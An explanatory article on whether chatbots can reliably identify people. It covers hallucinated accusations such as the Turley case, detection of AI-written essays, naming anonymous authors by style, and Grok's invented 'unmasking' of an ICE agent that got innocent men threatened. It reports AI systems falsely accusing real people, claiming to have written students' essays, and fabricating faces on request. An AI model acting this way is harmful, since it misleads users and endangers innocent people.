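Nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly why the model named Turley. His prominence may have made his name more likely to come up in a list of law professors, and so more likely to be attached to the accusation. Documents also report accusations far more often than they report that someone has never faced one, so a model can be trained on many documents about a professor without any of them ruling out a harassment complaint.

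Above the Law's *Jonathan Turley Finds A Way To Make ChatGPT All About Him* (2023) objects that Volokh's prompts seem designed to trigger a hallucination. This is partly fair, since Volokh's test can't show how often the chatbot accuses innocent people in ordinary use. But a student or journalist researching harassment could easily type the same request, and Volokh was not the only one to get such a result. The College Fix's *ChatGPT makes up stories to accuse professors of sexual misconduct* reports that its staff asked the same question and got five accusations, each attributed to a real newspaper. Even when Volokh asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six real crimes by real law professors, at least four of the six items it gave him seemed to be made up, he writes on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy.

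Other questions assume that a named person did something wrong. Someone who asks what their accountant went to prison for has ruled out the most likely answer, which is that the accountant never went to prison. The question also has many possible wrong answers, so the argument about rare facts applies to it much better than to a yes-or-no question, which has only one. A user's one-sided account of a quarrel can have a similar effect. Developers know about the problem, and Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has a section on false premises.

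By late 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT returned an error message when users asked about Turley, according to 404 Media's *Not Just David Mayer*. Blocking a name is a cruder fix than better training because it prevents true answers about the person as well as false ones. It also depends on someone knowing about the false claim, and most people in Turley's position would not know.

### What web search fixes and what it adds

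A chatbot with web search would have been more likely to answer Volokh's question correctly, because it could have looked for actual cases, and a link to the supposed Washington Post article would have failed. Search can also find an appeal or a correction published after the model was trained.

But search involves several steps, and each can introduce an error. The system turns the question into a query, fetches matching pages, selects passages and writes an answer from them. A query that contains a person's name can return pages about anyone with that name, as in MacIsaac's case. The risk is especially high for an obscure person with a notorious namesake, because most of the pages will be about the namesake.

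The wording of a query can also lead to false claims. A user who adds "scam" to a company's name is likely to get pages about scams. UTS (2026) describes how adding the word led Google to link two Munich publishers to scams they had nothing to do with.

The web pages a chatbot finds may be wrong, or may repeat what another chatbot made up. Turley (2024) recounts in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that after ChatGPT falsely accused him, The Washington Post found that Microsoft's Bing chatbot repeated the claim. A user who asked both chatbots might have taken their agreement as confirmation, but neither had any real evidence. Even Turley's denial can mislead a chatbot, because an article containing it has his name and the accusation on the same page, which is what a search engine looks for.

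Finally, the model can introduce errors when it writes the answer. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) points out that AI Overviews rewrite other people's words instead of quoting them. If a report says that police arrested a man and a court acquitted him, a careless rewrite can mention the arrest but omit the acquittal. It can also combine two reports about different men, as Chiang and Lee's biographies did. Engadget's *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* mentions a recent study that found that AI Overviews regularly contain claims that their cited sources do not support.

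Search therefore replaces some inventions with mix-ups. This probably helps users overall, because most questions are answered correctly on some page. It is less clearly good for a private person whom few pages mention. When a search finds nothing useful about them, a model that has learned to guess may still answer from memory.

### How often current models get facts wrong

Developers and independent testers publish error rates for factual questions, but the rates differ enormously because they count different things.

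| Test | Recent result | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| AA-Omniscience, a test of knowledge in 42 fields | GPT-6 Astra: 51%; the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol: 92% | Wrong answers, as a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly |
| ECLeKTic, questions in 12 languages | Claude Mythos Preview: 12.1% | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
| OpenAI's prompts modelled on real ChatGPT use | GPT-5.2: 0.8% of claims; 5.8% of responses | False claims; responses with at least one major error |

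The first row, dated September 2026, comes from Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm. GPT-6 Astra's 51% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not among all questions. If a model answers 70 questions out of 100 correctly, at that rate it gives a wrong answer to about 15 of the other 30 and declines the rest. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 92%, it would give about 28 wrong answers. That is a large improvement between two models from the same company, and Artificial Analysis says accuracy did not fall as a result. But even the newer model guesses wrongly about as often as it admits that it doesn't have the answer.

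A model that knows more isn't necessarily better at judging when to decline to answer. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Claude Fable 5 ranked first among the tested models for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it could have declined.

The ECLeKTic figure comes from hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's system card, in *Honesty & Hallucinations*. ECLeKTic's questions draw on Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them, so it is a rough test of less widely repeated facts. But a subject with a Wikipedia article is far better documented than most people.

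The low figures in the last row are for everyday prompts, which include many easy questions. AIgazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40* reports that an AI model with web access did the grading, so the count may leave out errors that the grader also makes or cannot check online. GPT-5.2 is also several versions behind OpenAI's current models. Developers' own figures generally need some caution. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does not always properly explain how the company ran its tests (*OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, 2026).

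None of these figures is an error rate for questions about people, let alone private individuals. To measure one, testers need to know the right answers, which for private individuals may be scattered across court files or not recorded anywhere. Collecting them would mean compiling sensitive information about people who never agreed to it. Some developers test whether a model refuses to describe private individuals, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how often the model's answers are right.

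Most benchmarks also miss statements that mislead without being false. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 50 benchmarks of misleading output and found that all tested for made-up content, but only 18% tested for leaving out relevant facts. An answer that reports a man's arrest and omits his acquittal could pass most of these tests.

Even an accurate error rate for questions about people would not be enough to calculate a likelihood ratio, because it would count a wrong date of birth, a missed conviction and an invented one together, although only the last accuses an innocent person. Testers could measure the ratio by asking the chatbot about people whose records they had already checked. They would also need to vary the wording, because a chatbot that does well when asked whether someone has a conviction may do much worse when asked what the conviction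 was for.

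## Can a chatbot tell who wrote a text?

In May 2023 Jared Mumm, who taught animal science at Texas A&M University–Commerce, emailed his students about their last three essays. He had pasted each one into ChatGPT twice and asked whether it had written the text. According to the Rolling Stone report quoted in Slashdot's *Professor Failed More Than Half His Class*, ChatGPT claimed to have written every essay. Inside Higher Ed reported that the whole class would get an X, meaning "incomplete", and that anyone Mumm judged guilty would get a zero.

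The outcome was less severe than the headlines suggested. Texas A&M University-Commerce said in a statement that nobody had failed the class and that it had barred nobody from graduating over the matter. Some students had a grade of X while Mumm looked into their work. By the time of the statement, the university had cleared several of them, one had admitted using ChatGPT in the course, and several others had chosen to write a new assignment. Mumm later reversed his position, according to the local radio station KETR (*ChatGPT episode at A&M-Commerce receives national attention on social media*). Even by these accounts, students who had done nothing wrong had to defend themselves in the last days of their degrees.

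A Reddit user tried Mumm's method on Mumm's own writing. The user gave ChatGPT a passage from his doctoral dissertation on pig farming, and it answered that a language model could have generated the passage. The user also gave it Mumm's email to the class, and it answered, "Yes, I wrote the content you've shared." It added that if someone had used it to draft an email, it "wouldn't have a record of it".

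### No record to look up

That last remark was right, and it explains why the method fails. Mumm was asking whether ChatGPT had produced the essay for one of his students, and a chatbot ordinarily can't look that up. A "yes" is at best a guess based on the essay's style, and at worst mostly reflects the wording of the question.

If ChatGPT did claim every essay, its accusations had a likelihood ratio of 1, so the one admission doesn't vindicate the method.

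The company that runs a chatbot may be able to answer Mumm's question by searching its stored conversations for the essay's sentences. Teachers can't do this, and a search open to everyone would let people probe what others had typed. A match would also need some interpretation, because a student who wrote an essay and then asked ChatGPT to fix the spelling would leave nearly the same text in the log as one who had asked for the whole essay.

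A *watermark* is another way to trace a text to its source. The developer adjusts how the model chooses words so that its text contains a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but software with the right key can find. This only works for models whose developers add a watermark, and heavy rewriting can remove it, so finding no watermark is little evidence of who wrote an essay.

### Do models recognise their own text?

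A model might still recognise its own writing without any record of it, as people sometimes recognise an old essay they have forgotten writing. To test this, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, showed a model two summaries of the same news article, one its own and one by a person or another model, and asked which was its own. GPT-4 was right 73.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers mainly wanted to know why models rate their own summaries above others, and they found that this preference grew when they trained two weaker models to recognise their own text better.

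The models did much worse when given only one text at a time, as in Mumm's case. GPT-4 nearly always answered that it had not written a summary, even when it had. GPT-3.5, which ran the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, tended to answer that it had written whatever it was given. A teacher could therefore have suspected most of a class or almost nobody, depending on which version of ChatGPT they used.

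In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the single-text test with ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so a model that always answered "no" would be right 90% of the time. The models' average accuracy was 82% on texts of about 100 words and 72% on texts of about 500 words. GPT-5 almost never claimed a text, and in one case its reasoning was that claiming authorship without certainty "isn't a good idea". GLM-4.5 claimed nearly half of the texts. When the researchers listed all ten models and asked which had written a text, the answers were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about as often as random guesses. None of these texts came from a person, so the test doesn't show how often the models would claim a student's essay.

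Models do seem to contain some trace of authorship. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain open models were about each next word as they processed a text. Every model in its main comparison was less uncertain about its own text than about any other model's. The effect was essentially absent in the smallest models and strongest in the largest. But this kind of measurement requires access to the model's probabilities, and a teacher who asks a chatbot sees only its written answer.

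The newest models are much better at recognising which company's model wrote a text. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, generated stories, news articles and op-eds with 34 models from 11 companies. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, named the right company for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, but for only 35% of the rest. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. It hardly ever named the exact model, and did so for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. So even now, when a chatbot claims "Claude wrote this", the text could be from another company's model, and the claim does not show whether a particular student asked for it.

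### Newer models can often spot AI writing

A teacher usually doesn't care which model wrote an essay, only whether a person did. That question is easier, and the answer has changed a lot since 2023. Desai and colleagues tested recent models, without web access or other tools, on texts from 24 datasets, including student essays, news and fiction. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts written by people, some of them essays by learners of English, and caught 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector, flagged none of the human texts and caught about as many of the AI ones. One of the researchers works for Pangram, though the finding that Gemini did nearly as well does little to promote the company's detector.

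Not all chatbots can do this well. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model that Google released in July 2026, flagged 18% of the human texts and 91% of the fully AI-written ones in a slightly wider set that included other languages. Its likelihood ratio was therefore about 5, compared with roughly 300 for Carbon on the same texts. Both are Gemini models, and a teacher who asked Gemini may not know which one answered.

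The researchers also used a better prompt than Mumm did. It asked for specific observations with quotations before a verdict, which made the verdicts more accurate, and it never asked the model whether it had written the text itself. The reported error rates may be slightly too low, because most of the human texts came from public datasets. On 1,000 news articles published after the models came out, the leading models flagged as AI-written between 0.5% and 5% of those that Pangram considered human. Some of these may not be errors, since nobody knows for sure who wrote the articles.

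A student might also cheat by taking an argument from a chatbot and writing it up in their own words. Carbon spotted this kind of AI use in 62% of cases, but there were only 50 cases, all short stories, so this is weak evidence about coursework.

### Trained detectors and the people they accuse

A trained AI-text detector is a separate program that scores how likely it is that a machine wrote a text. In a 2023 study reprinted in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), seven popular early detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as machine-written, but almost no essays by American eighth-graders. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, replied that its own product showed a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as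 AI-Generated* (2026).

Current detectors vary so much that an average error rate would be meaningless. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 publicly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. Some flagged almost none of the manuscripts as AI-written, and one flagged them all.

| Detector | Texts by people | Share wrongly flagged |
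|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | Mixed English texts (Desai and colleagues) | 0.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, asked directly | The same texts | 0.01% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, asked directly | The same texts | 2.15% |
| Binoculars | Non-native academic writing (Park and colleagues) | 0.0% |
| MAGE | The same manuscripts | 16.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | The same manuscripts | 25.2% |
| RoBERTa | The same manuscripts | 93.1% |

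Park and colleagues also had professionally edited versions of these manuscripts. Compared with the unedited versions, Fast-DetectGPT flagged more of the edited ones (31.6%), while MAGE flagged fewer (7.6%). Professional editing could therefore make one detector more likely to flag a paper and another less likely.

Many disputes will be about text that a person wrote and an AI then polished, and even the best detectors give results that are hard to use in these cases. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, on abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Neither flagged any of the originals, but after an AI had lightly edited them, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Whether those are errors depends on the rules of the course, since some teachers allow AI proofreading. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of the AI rewrites that had been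 treated to disguise AI writing. A student who openly used AI to correct their grammar may therefore be at greater risk than one who set out to cheat and disguised the result.

Both detectors can label a text "mixed" instead of "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested them on essays written before ChatGPT existed, and both very rarely gave the "AI" label. But GPTZero's error rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence results as errors. A university that treats "mixed" as a finding of guilt therefore can't rely on the error rate for "AI".

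A detector's score is also hard for a student to answer. A plagiarism checker can show the source a student allegedly copied, so the student can compare it with their own text, but a detector has no source to show. Recent chatbots do give reasons, such as a neatly stated moral or too many hedges, though plenty of people write like that.

### How many of the accused are innocent?

Suppose a university checks 1,000 essays, of which 100 are machine-written. Its detector catches 90 of those 100 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 900, which is 18. If the university accuses every student whose essay is flagged, 18 of the 108 accused, or one in six, are innocent. Many people would mistake the 2% error rate, which is the share of honest students who are flagged, for the chance that an accused student is innocent.

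The share of accused people who are innocent depends on the detector's error rate and on how common cheating is. Throughout the table, the detector catches 90% of cheaters.

| Honest essays wrongly flagged | Innocent among accused, if 100 in 1,000 essays are machine-written | If 10 in 1,000 are |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 2% | 17% | 69% |
| 25% | 71% | 96% |

For essays written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, the top row is probably the closest match to the best current detectors. That is a real change from 2023, and it makes a flag from such a detector a good reason to look more closely. The flag alone still doesn't justify a penalty. A teacher rarely knows how the detector performs on writing like their students', and the test results don't cover the lightly edited essays that cause many of the arguments. The teacher also rarely knows how common cheating is in the class,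 and if nobody cheated, every flagged student is innocent however good the detector is.

### Comparing a student's answers with a chatbot's

Some teachers put an exam question to a chatbot and compare its answer with the student's. TechSpot's *University of Minnesota sued by student* describes how this happened to Haishan Yang, a doctoral student at the university, after he took an exam remotely in August 2024. He had eight hours to write three essays and could use notes and books but not AI. All four graders doubted that he had written the answers himself. Two of them gave the questions to ChatGPT and found its answers extremely similar to his in structure, language and content. The university expelled Yang, who denied using AI and sued.

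Yang lost in both federal court (LCW, *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case*, 2025) and state court. On 2 February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld his expulsion and found that substantial evidence supported it (Brown, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*, 2026). A court applying that standard asks whether the university had enough evidence for its decision, not whether the judges would have reached the same one. The rulings therefore don't prove that Yang used ChatGPT or endorse the comparison as a test.

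The comparison is better than Mumm's method because it produces something that both sides can examine. But a good student and a chatbot may give similar answers because they learned from the same textbooks. To judge how much a resemblance means, the graders would need to compare ChatGPT's answers with those of students who certainly didn't use it, such as students who sat similar exams before 2022. An odd phrase or an invented reference that appears in both answers would be much stronger evidence than a shared structure.

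In October 2026, another accused student, at the University of Houston-Downtown, successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work (Wallace, 2026, *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*).

In May 2026 readers accused Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, of using AI for a story that had won a regional Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Nazir denied it. The AI detector Pangram had labelled the story 100% AI, according to The Week's *AI row casts a shadow over literary prize*. Sigrid Rausing, the publisher of Granta, the magazine that had put the story online, then asked Claude about it. In the part of the response that Rausing (2026) published, Claude concluded that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human", but also pointed to passages that didn't fit that conclusion. Rausing acknowledged that the critique might itself reflect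 AI bias.

The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, interviewed the regional winners about how they had worked and examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. It didn't use AI tools in its review. On 22 June it announced it was satisfied that AI had not written the winning stories (Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*). Nazir later won the overall prize. Scroll.in reported that Granta has stopped publishing the prize's winners.

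Pangram and Claude judged the same finished text, so they could easily have reacted to the same features of its style. The drafts were a different kind of evidence because they could show how the story developed. Someone could fake drafts, but the investigators could question the writer about them. Unlike a detector's error rate, which describes thousands of texts, drafts and an interview are specific to the text in dispute.

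### Naming the author of an anonymous text

Someone who receives an anonymous complaint or a harsh review may want to know who wrote it. The newest models have become surprisingly good at this too. Desai and colleagues had access to 15,136 reviews of papers submitted in 2020 to ICML, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. Claude Fable 5.2 saw one review at a time, without web access or a list of candidates, and named the right person for 55% of them. It also gave the right username for 31% of recent Reddit comments, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which was released less than two months earlier.

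People seem to be much worse than language models at telling who wrote a text. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers picked a paper's author correctly from a short list 11% of the time, and language models did so 42% of the time.

The models are much better at identifying people who have published a lot. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of the comments by Redditors with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the previous year, but 2% of those by people with none. Desai and colleagues could predict whether a model would succeed by giving it a person's name and asking it to rate its familiarity with them from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 76% of the conference reviews by people it rated 3, and none of those by people it rated 0.

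Fable 5.2's stated confidence was also informative. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, by contrast, reported the highest average confidence of the five models tested but named only 5% of the conference reviewers correctly.

Correctly identifying a writer can do serious harm. Desai and colleagues mention reviewers who could face retaliation from people whose papers they rejected, as well as whistleblowers, activists and survivors of abuse. These people have few ways to protect themselves. When an AI rewrote Reddit comments to disguise their style, Opus 5.5's success rate fell only from 17% to 10%. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what existing models have already learned from them. Even the two models that refused most often refused to help with under 2% of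 the texts.

When a chatbot names the wrong writer, it harms someone who didn't write the text. Opus 5.5 named the right writer for none of the 91 stories by authors unfamiliar to it, so anyone it did name had not written the story. It is likely to name someone better known who writes about similar things. Asking again can expose some of these guesses, because the name may change. In five runs on the same Reddit comments, Fable 5.2 gave the same name every time for only a third of them, and most of the changes were from one wrong name to another.

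A manager might paste in an anonymous complaint along with a list of the staff. A list of candidates raised Fable 5.2's accuracy on a sample of the conference reviews from 55% to 76%. But those reviewers were researchers with published work, while most office workers have written little that a model could have learned from. The list also means that a wrong answer names a colleague, who may find it hard to prove that they didn't write the complaint unless they help the manager find out who did.

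Someone could frame a person by having a chatbot imitate their writing. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write Reddit comments in the style of particular users, giving it only their usernames and the forum, and then asked it who had written the comments. Of the 166 users whom it knew well and had already identified from real comments, it named 74 as the author of at least one imitation.

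## Can a chatbot tell who is in a picture or behind an event?

On 7 January 2026 an agent of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car in Minneapolis. The agent wore a mask in bystanders' videos, and officials did not name him. Users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to show his face. One typed "Hey @grok remove this person's face mask", according to an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily, and Grok promptly produced a realistic picture of an unmasked man.

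Within hours the picture was circulating with a name, Steve Grove. At least two men with similar names had nothing to do with the shooting. Steven Grove, who owns a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, woke the next morning to accusations all over his Facebook pages. "I never go by 'Steve,'" he told a local newspaper, as quoted in MPR News' *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent*. He received threats against himself and his family. *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent* (Tuquero, 2026) reported that Meta removed his personal Facebook account and quickly rejected his appeal.

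The other man is the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. *False Identification of ICE Shooter as "Steve Grove" Targets Unrelated Individuals* (Hillis, 2026) quotes a post that urged people to find his address and added, "We will be his nightmare!" Others accused his newspaper of covering up the truth, and some called for a boycott even after it had named a different man as the agent.

### Where the face and the name came from

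There is good evidence that Grok made at least some of the faces. Duke (2026), in *Photos Of Unmasked ICE Agent Involved In Renee Nicole Good Shooting*, found a post captioned "I asked Grok to remove his mask." But several versions circulated, and Tuquero could not establish which accounts had shared the viral ones first.

Grok is not known to have produced the name. Thompson (2026), in *Steve Grove Is NOT The Name Of The ICE Agent*, found it in a Facebook post from the day of the shooting that urged people to demand Grove's prosecution, but could not tell how the name became attached to the agent. Renée DiResta, an expert on disinformation, told the publisher that people had probably run the invented face through a reverse image search, which returned the wrong man. Gizmodo's *Stop Using AI to Unmask the ICE Agent Who Killed Renee Good* (2026) gives a similar explanation but also suggests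 the name may have come from the publisher.

DiResta's explanation seems more likely, though nobody has produced the search itself. Tuquero noticed that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the generated pictures, which would be an odd coincidence if the rumour had started with a newspaper executive's name.

Reporters found the agent's name without using his face. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem mentioned that a fleeing driver had dragged the same officer the previous June. Court records from that case name the officer as Jonathan Ross, Fortune (2026) reported. The Star Tribune published his name on 8 January. Anyone who doubted the identification could check the court file, whereas the people who named Grove had no comparable evidence.

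### Why software cannot recover a hidden face

Suppose two men look identical except that one has a scar on his chin. If both wear the same mask over their chins, a camera takes the same photograph of each. No program, however powerful, can work out from that photograph whether the man in it has the scar, because the photograph contains no information about it.

An image generator asked to remove a mask from someone's face draws a plausible chin and mouth, and the result looks like a photograph. It bases them on the chins and mouths that tend to appear below similar eyes in the many pictures it learned from. This is called *inpainting*.

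Cooper and Farid (2026), in *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification*, removed the lower half of 400 faces and had ChatGPT and Gemini restore them. Grok restored 80 of the 400. A face recognition program scored how closely each restoration matched the original, with 1 being a perfect match. Two real photographs of the same person scored 0.71 on average, and photographs of two different people of the same gender and race scored 0.04. Gemini's restorations averaged 0.52, Grok's 0.51 and ChatGPT's 0.34.

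So the restored faces were much closer to the right person than a random stranger's face would be, partly because their upper halves were real, with the same lighting and pose as the original. Gizmodo's comparison of an unmasked picture to a random photo from the internet is therefore a little too harsh. However, a restored face can be closer than a stranger's and still be useless for finding one man among millions.

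Cooper and Farid also took press photographs of 91 US senators in medical masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. The operator sets the threshold at which two faces count as a match. A stricter threshold rejects more strangers but misses the right person more often. The last column below is calculated for a search of 12 million people.

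| Strangers who match by mistake | Unmasked senators who fail to match their own portrait | Strangers who would match in a database of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 120,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 28.6% | 1,200 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 52.3% | 12 |

At the strictest setting, the search misses the right person about half the time and still returns a dozen strangers. The likelihood ratio is roughly 480,000, meaning that a match is that many times more likely for the right person than for a stranger. But before the search, the odds that any given person was the right one were about 1 to 12 million, so each person it returns has only about a 4% chance of being the right one.

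Even that may be optimistic, because Cooper and Farid set their thresholds using pairs of real photographs and did not measure how often an invented face matches a stranger. If image generators tend to draw typical faces, the true number of false matches could be higher. Senators are also among the most photographed people in America, and their uncovered faces may have been in the models' training data. For comparison, at the same strict setting, two good photographs of the same person failed to match only about once in 20,000 pairs.

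Asking a chatbot to unmask the same person again produces a different face. Cooper and Farid had ChatGPT unmask one senator 100 times, and the scores comparing the results with the real face ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. Someone who sees only one picture, as most people on X did, can't tell that the faces vary.

### Blurred pictures are a different problem

A blurred or badly lit face is still partly visible, so software has some detail to use. *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition* (2025) reports that enhancement raised recognition by 55.4 percentage points. However, the researchers had degraded the photographs themselves and tested only one recognition program. Real security footage usually has several faults at once.

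Norman and Farid (2025), in *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?*, got a less encouraging result. They gave a recognition program line-ups that contained a second photograph of the right person and five lookalikes. It picked the right person 89.5% of the time. When software restored the faces in the line-ups by turning them to the front and sharpening them, accuracy fell to 77.8%. Restoring only the line-ups that a second program flagged as likely failures raised accuracy to 92.8%. Restoration helped with some difficult pictures but spoiled many that had been fine, and a person who pastes a screenshot into a chatbot cannot tell which kind they have.

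Severe blurring can remove the details that identify a face. The *HDRFace* paper (2026), which describes a system for restoring poor-quality faces, acknowledges that no method "can uniquely recover details that are completely absent". *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) gets around this by giving the software a clear reference image and a description of the person's identity taken from a real photograph. That may be a good way to repair a family picture, but it doesn't help find an unknown suspect, because the user would first have to decide who the suspect is, and the software would then make the blurred face look more like that person.

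Enhancement can change the rest of a scene too. Later in January, federal agents in Minneapolis shot another person, Alex Pretti, and thousands of people shared a sharpened still from a real video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that one agent in the still has no head and that a leg has merged into a gun on the ground. People were arguing about whether Pretti had been holding a gun, so an invented detail like this could easily have become evidence for one side. A realistic but invented chin would not warn viewers that something is wrong the way a missing head does.

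### Searching with a real photograph

Face search compares an existing photograph with a database of others, and it has improved greatly. Patrick Grother, who works on face recognition at NIST, the US standards agency, put his own 2004 portrait in a database with portraits of 12 million other people. Ten programs found it from other photographs of him, including one in full profile.

*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) gives the conditions under which a search will succeed. The program must be a recent and leading one, the database must contain a photograph of the person that isn't too old, and the image must be reasonably good and unmanipulated. A face drawn by Grok fails the last condition because the drawing is itself a manipulation. The search for the masked agent may well have failed the second condition too, and if the right person isn't in the database, every name the search returns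 is wrong.

Real photographs can also produce false matches. Grother warns that tiny images, such as 32 by 24 pixels, can produce high match scores for the wrong person, and identical twins remain hard to tell apart. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. In one of them, police in Jacksonville Beach arrested a man named Dillon in 2023 for allegedly trying to lure a child from a McDonald's. Dillon told them he had been more than 300 miles away, but they relied on the match to dismiss his alibi, even though an alibi is one of the few things that can expose a false match.

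TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* reports that US Marshals arrested a woman named Lipps at gunpoint in Tennessee while she was babysitting. She is suing the city of Fargo and a detective for $10 million. American judges are starting to deal with such cases. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio sue the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud, allegedly on a face match alone. Prosecutors had dropped the charges after Osorio showed he was not at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling only allows the case to continue, and the detective denies wrongdoing.

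When a search starts from a real photograph, a careful person can compare the photograph with the match and look for differences. After an unmasking, this check is misleading. The search picks out a man because he resembles the invented face, so comparing the two will seem to confirm the match. The only fair comparison is with the original video, in which most of the agent's face was covered.

### Wrong names in breaking news

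A chatbot can also pass on a wrong name without looking at a picture. Retrieval usually makes answers more accurate, but it works badly in the first hours after an event, when the correct name may not be on any page.

On the night of 7 January, posts naming Steve Grove were easy to find, but the Star Tribune did not name the agent, Ross, until the next day. A chatbot that searched for the agent's name that night could have found many sources that all gave the wrong one. A better model could not have supplied the right name either. The correct answer was that nobody had publicly identified him, and models trained to guess tend not to give answers like that.

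Corrections don't entirely solve this. A fact-check puts the wrongly accused person's name on the same page as the accusation, as Turley's denial of the harassment story did, and a chatbot that repeats the name can seem to confirm the accusation.

There are many false names online for a chatbot to find. Two and a half weeks later, after the shooting of Alex Pretti, an Instagram post with over 45,000 views named Evan Kilgore as the killer. *Social media posts misidentify Alex Pretti shooter as Evan Kilgore* (Tuquero, 2026) reports that Kilgore is not a federal agent and was at home in Ohio. Nothing suggests that a chatbot started that rumour, and people have always made such mistakes.

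An AI-"enhanced" picture can make a correct identification look wrong, as well as point to an innocent person. After the activist Charlie Kirk was assassinated in September 2025, the FBI released security-camera images of the suspect, and people ran them through AI tools to get a clearer view. Cooper and Farid describe one widely shared result as having almost entirely fabricated facial features. Gizmodo reported that when police then arrested Tyler Robinson, some people were confused because his mugshot looked nothing like the pictures they had seen.

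Asking a chatbot to check the picture isn't a reliable safeguard. Gizmodo gave Gemini one of the fake images of the ICE agent, and it replied that this was "likely a real photograph, not AI-generated". Gemini can detect an invisible watermark that Google's image tools add, but this image came from elsewhere. One error doesn't show how often Gemini is wrong, but it illustrates how a user who hears that Gemini can recognise AI images may take "no watermark found" to mean "real".

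### Should an assistant put a name to a face?

Grok carried out unmasking requests in January 2026. When AFP asked xAI, Grok's developer, for comment, it received the automated reply "Legacy Media Lies". ChatGPT's and Gemini's image models also drew the missing faces when Cooper and Farid asked. The two described the task as academic research and used the developer interfaces, so ordinary users looking for a federal agent might get a different response.

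If a chatbot refuses to draw the face behind someone's mask, the user loses only a picture whose lower half would have been made up, and people who might resemble it are safer. A caption saying that the face is imaginary protects them less, because anyone can crop it out. Drawing several quite different faces for the same mask would at least show that each one is a guess, though people could still pick the one they liked.

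Whether a chatbot should name a person from a clear photograph is harder to decide, because the answer might be right. A correct name could help a stalker find a stranger photographed on a train, or help someone punish a protester. Models that can identify writers by their style pose the same danger to people who write anonymously. Refusing protects all of these people, as well as lookalikes who might be named by mistake.

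Some of the people a chatbot refuses when they ask it to identify someone have good reasons to ask. A blind user may want to know which relative is in a photograph, and a reporter may need to identify an official who has used force in public. A refusal also won't stop a determined person, since face search websites such as PimEyes are open to the public. But having to find one may deter someone who is merely angry and has a chatbot open.

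A sensible rule is that a chatbot should name someone in a picture only when it can point to evidence the user can check, such as a name badge in the photograph or a caption on a news page. This would let it identify a minister at a press conference but not guess the identity of a masked man. The rule is imperfect because a caption can be false, as happened when thousands of people shared pictures of "Steve Grove", but a reader can at least ask who wrote the caption and how they knew.

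## Can a chatbot judge a dispute after hearing one side?

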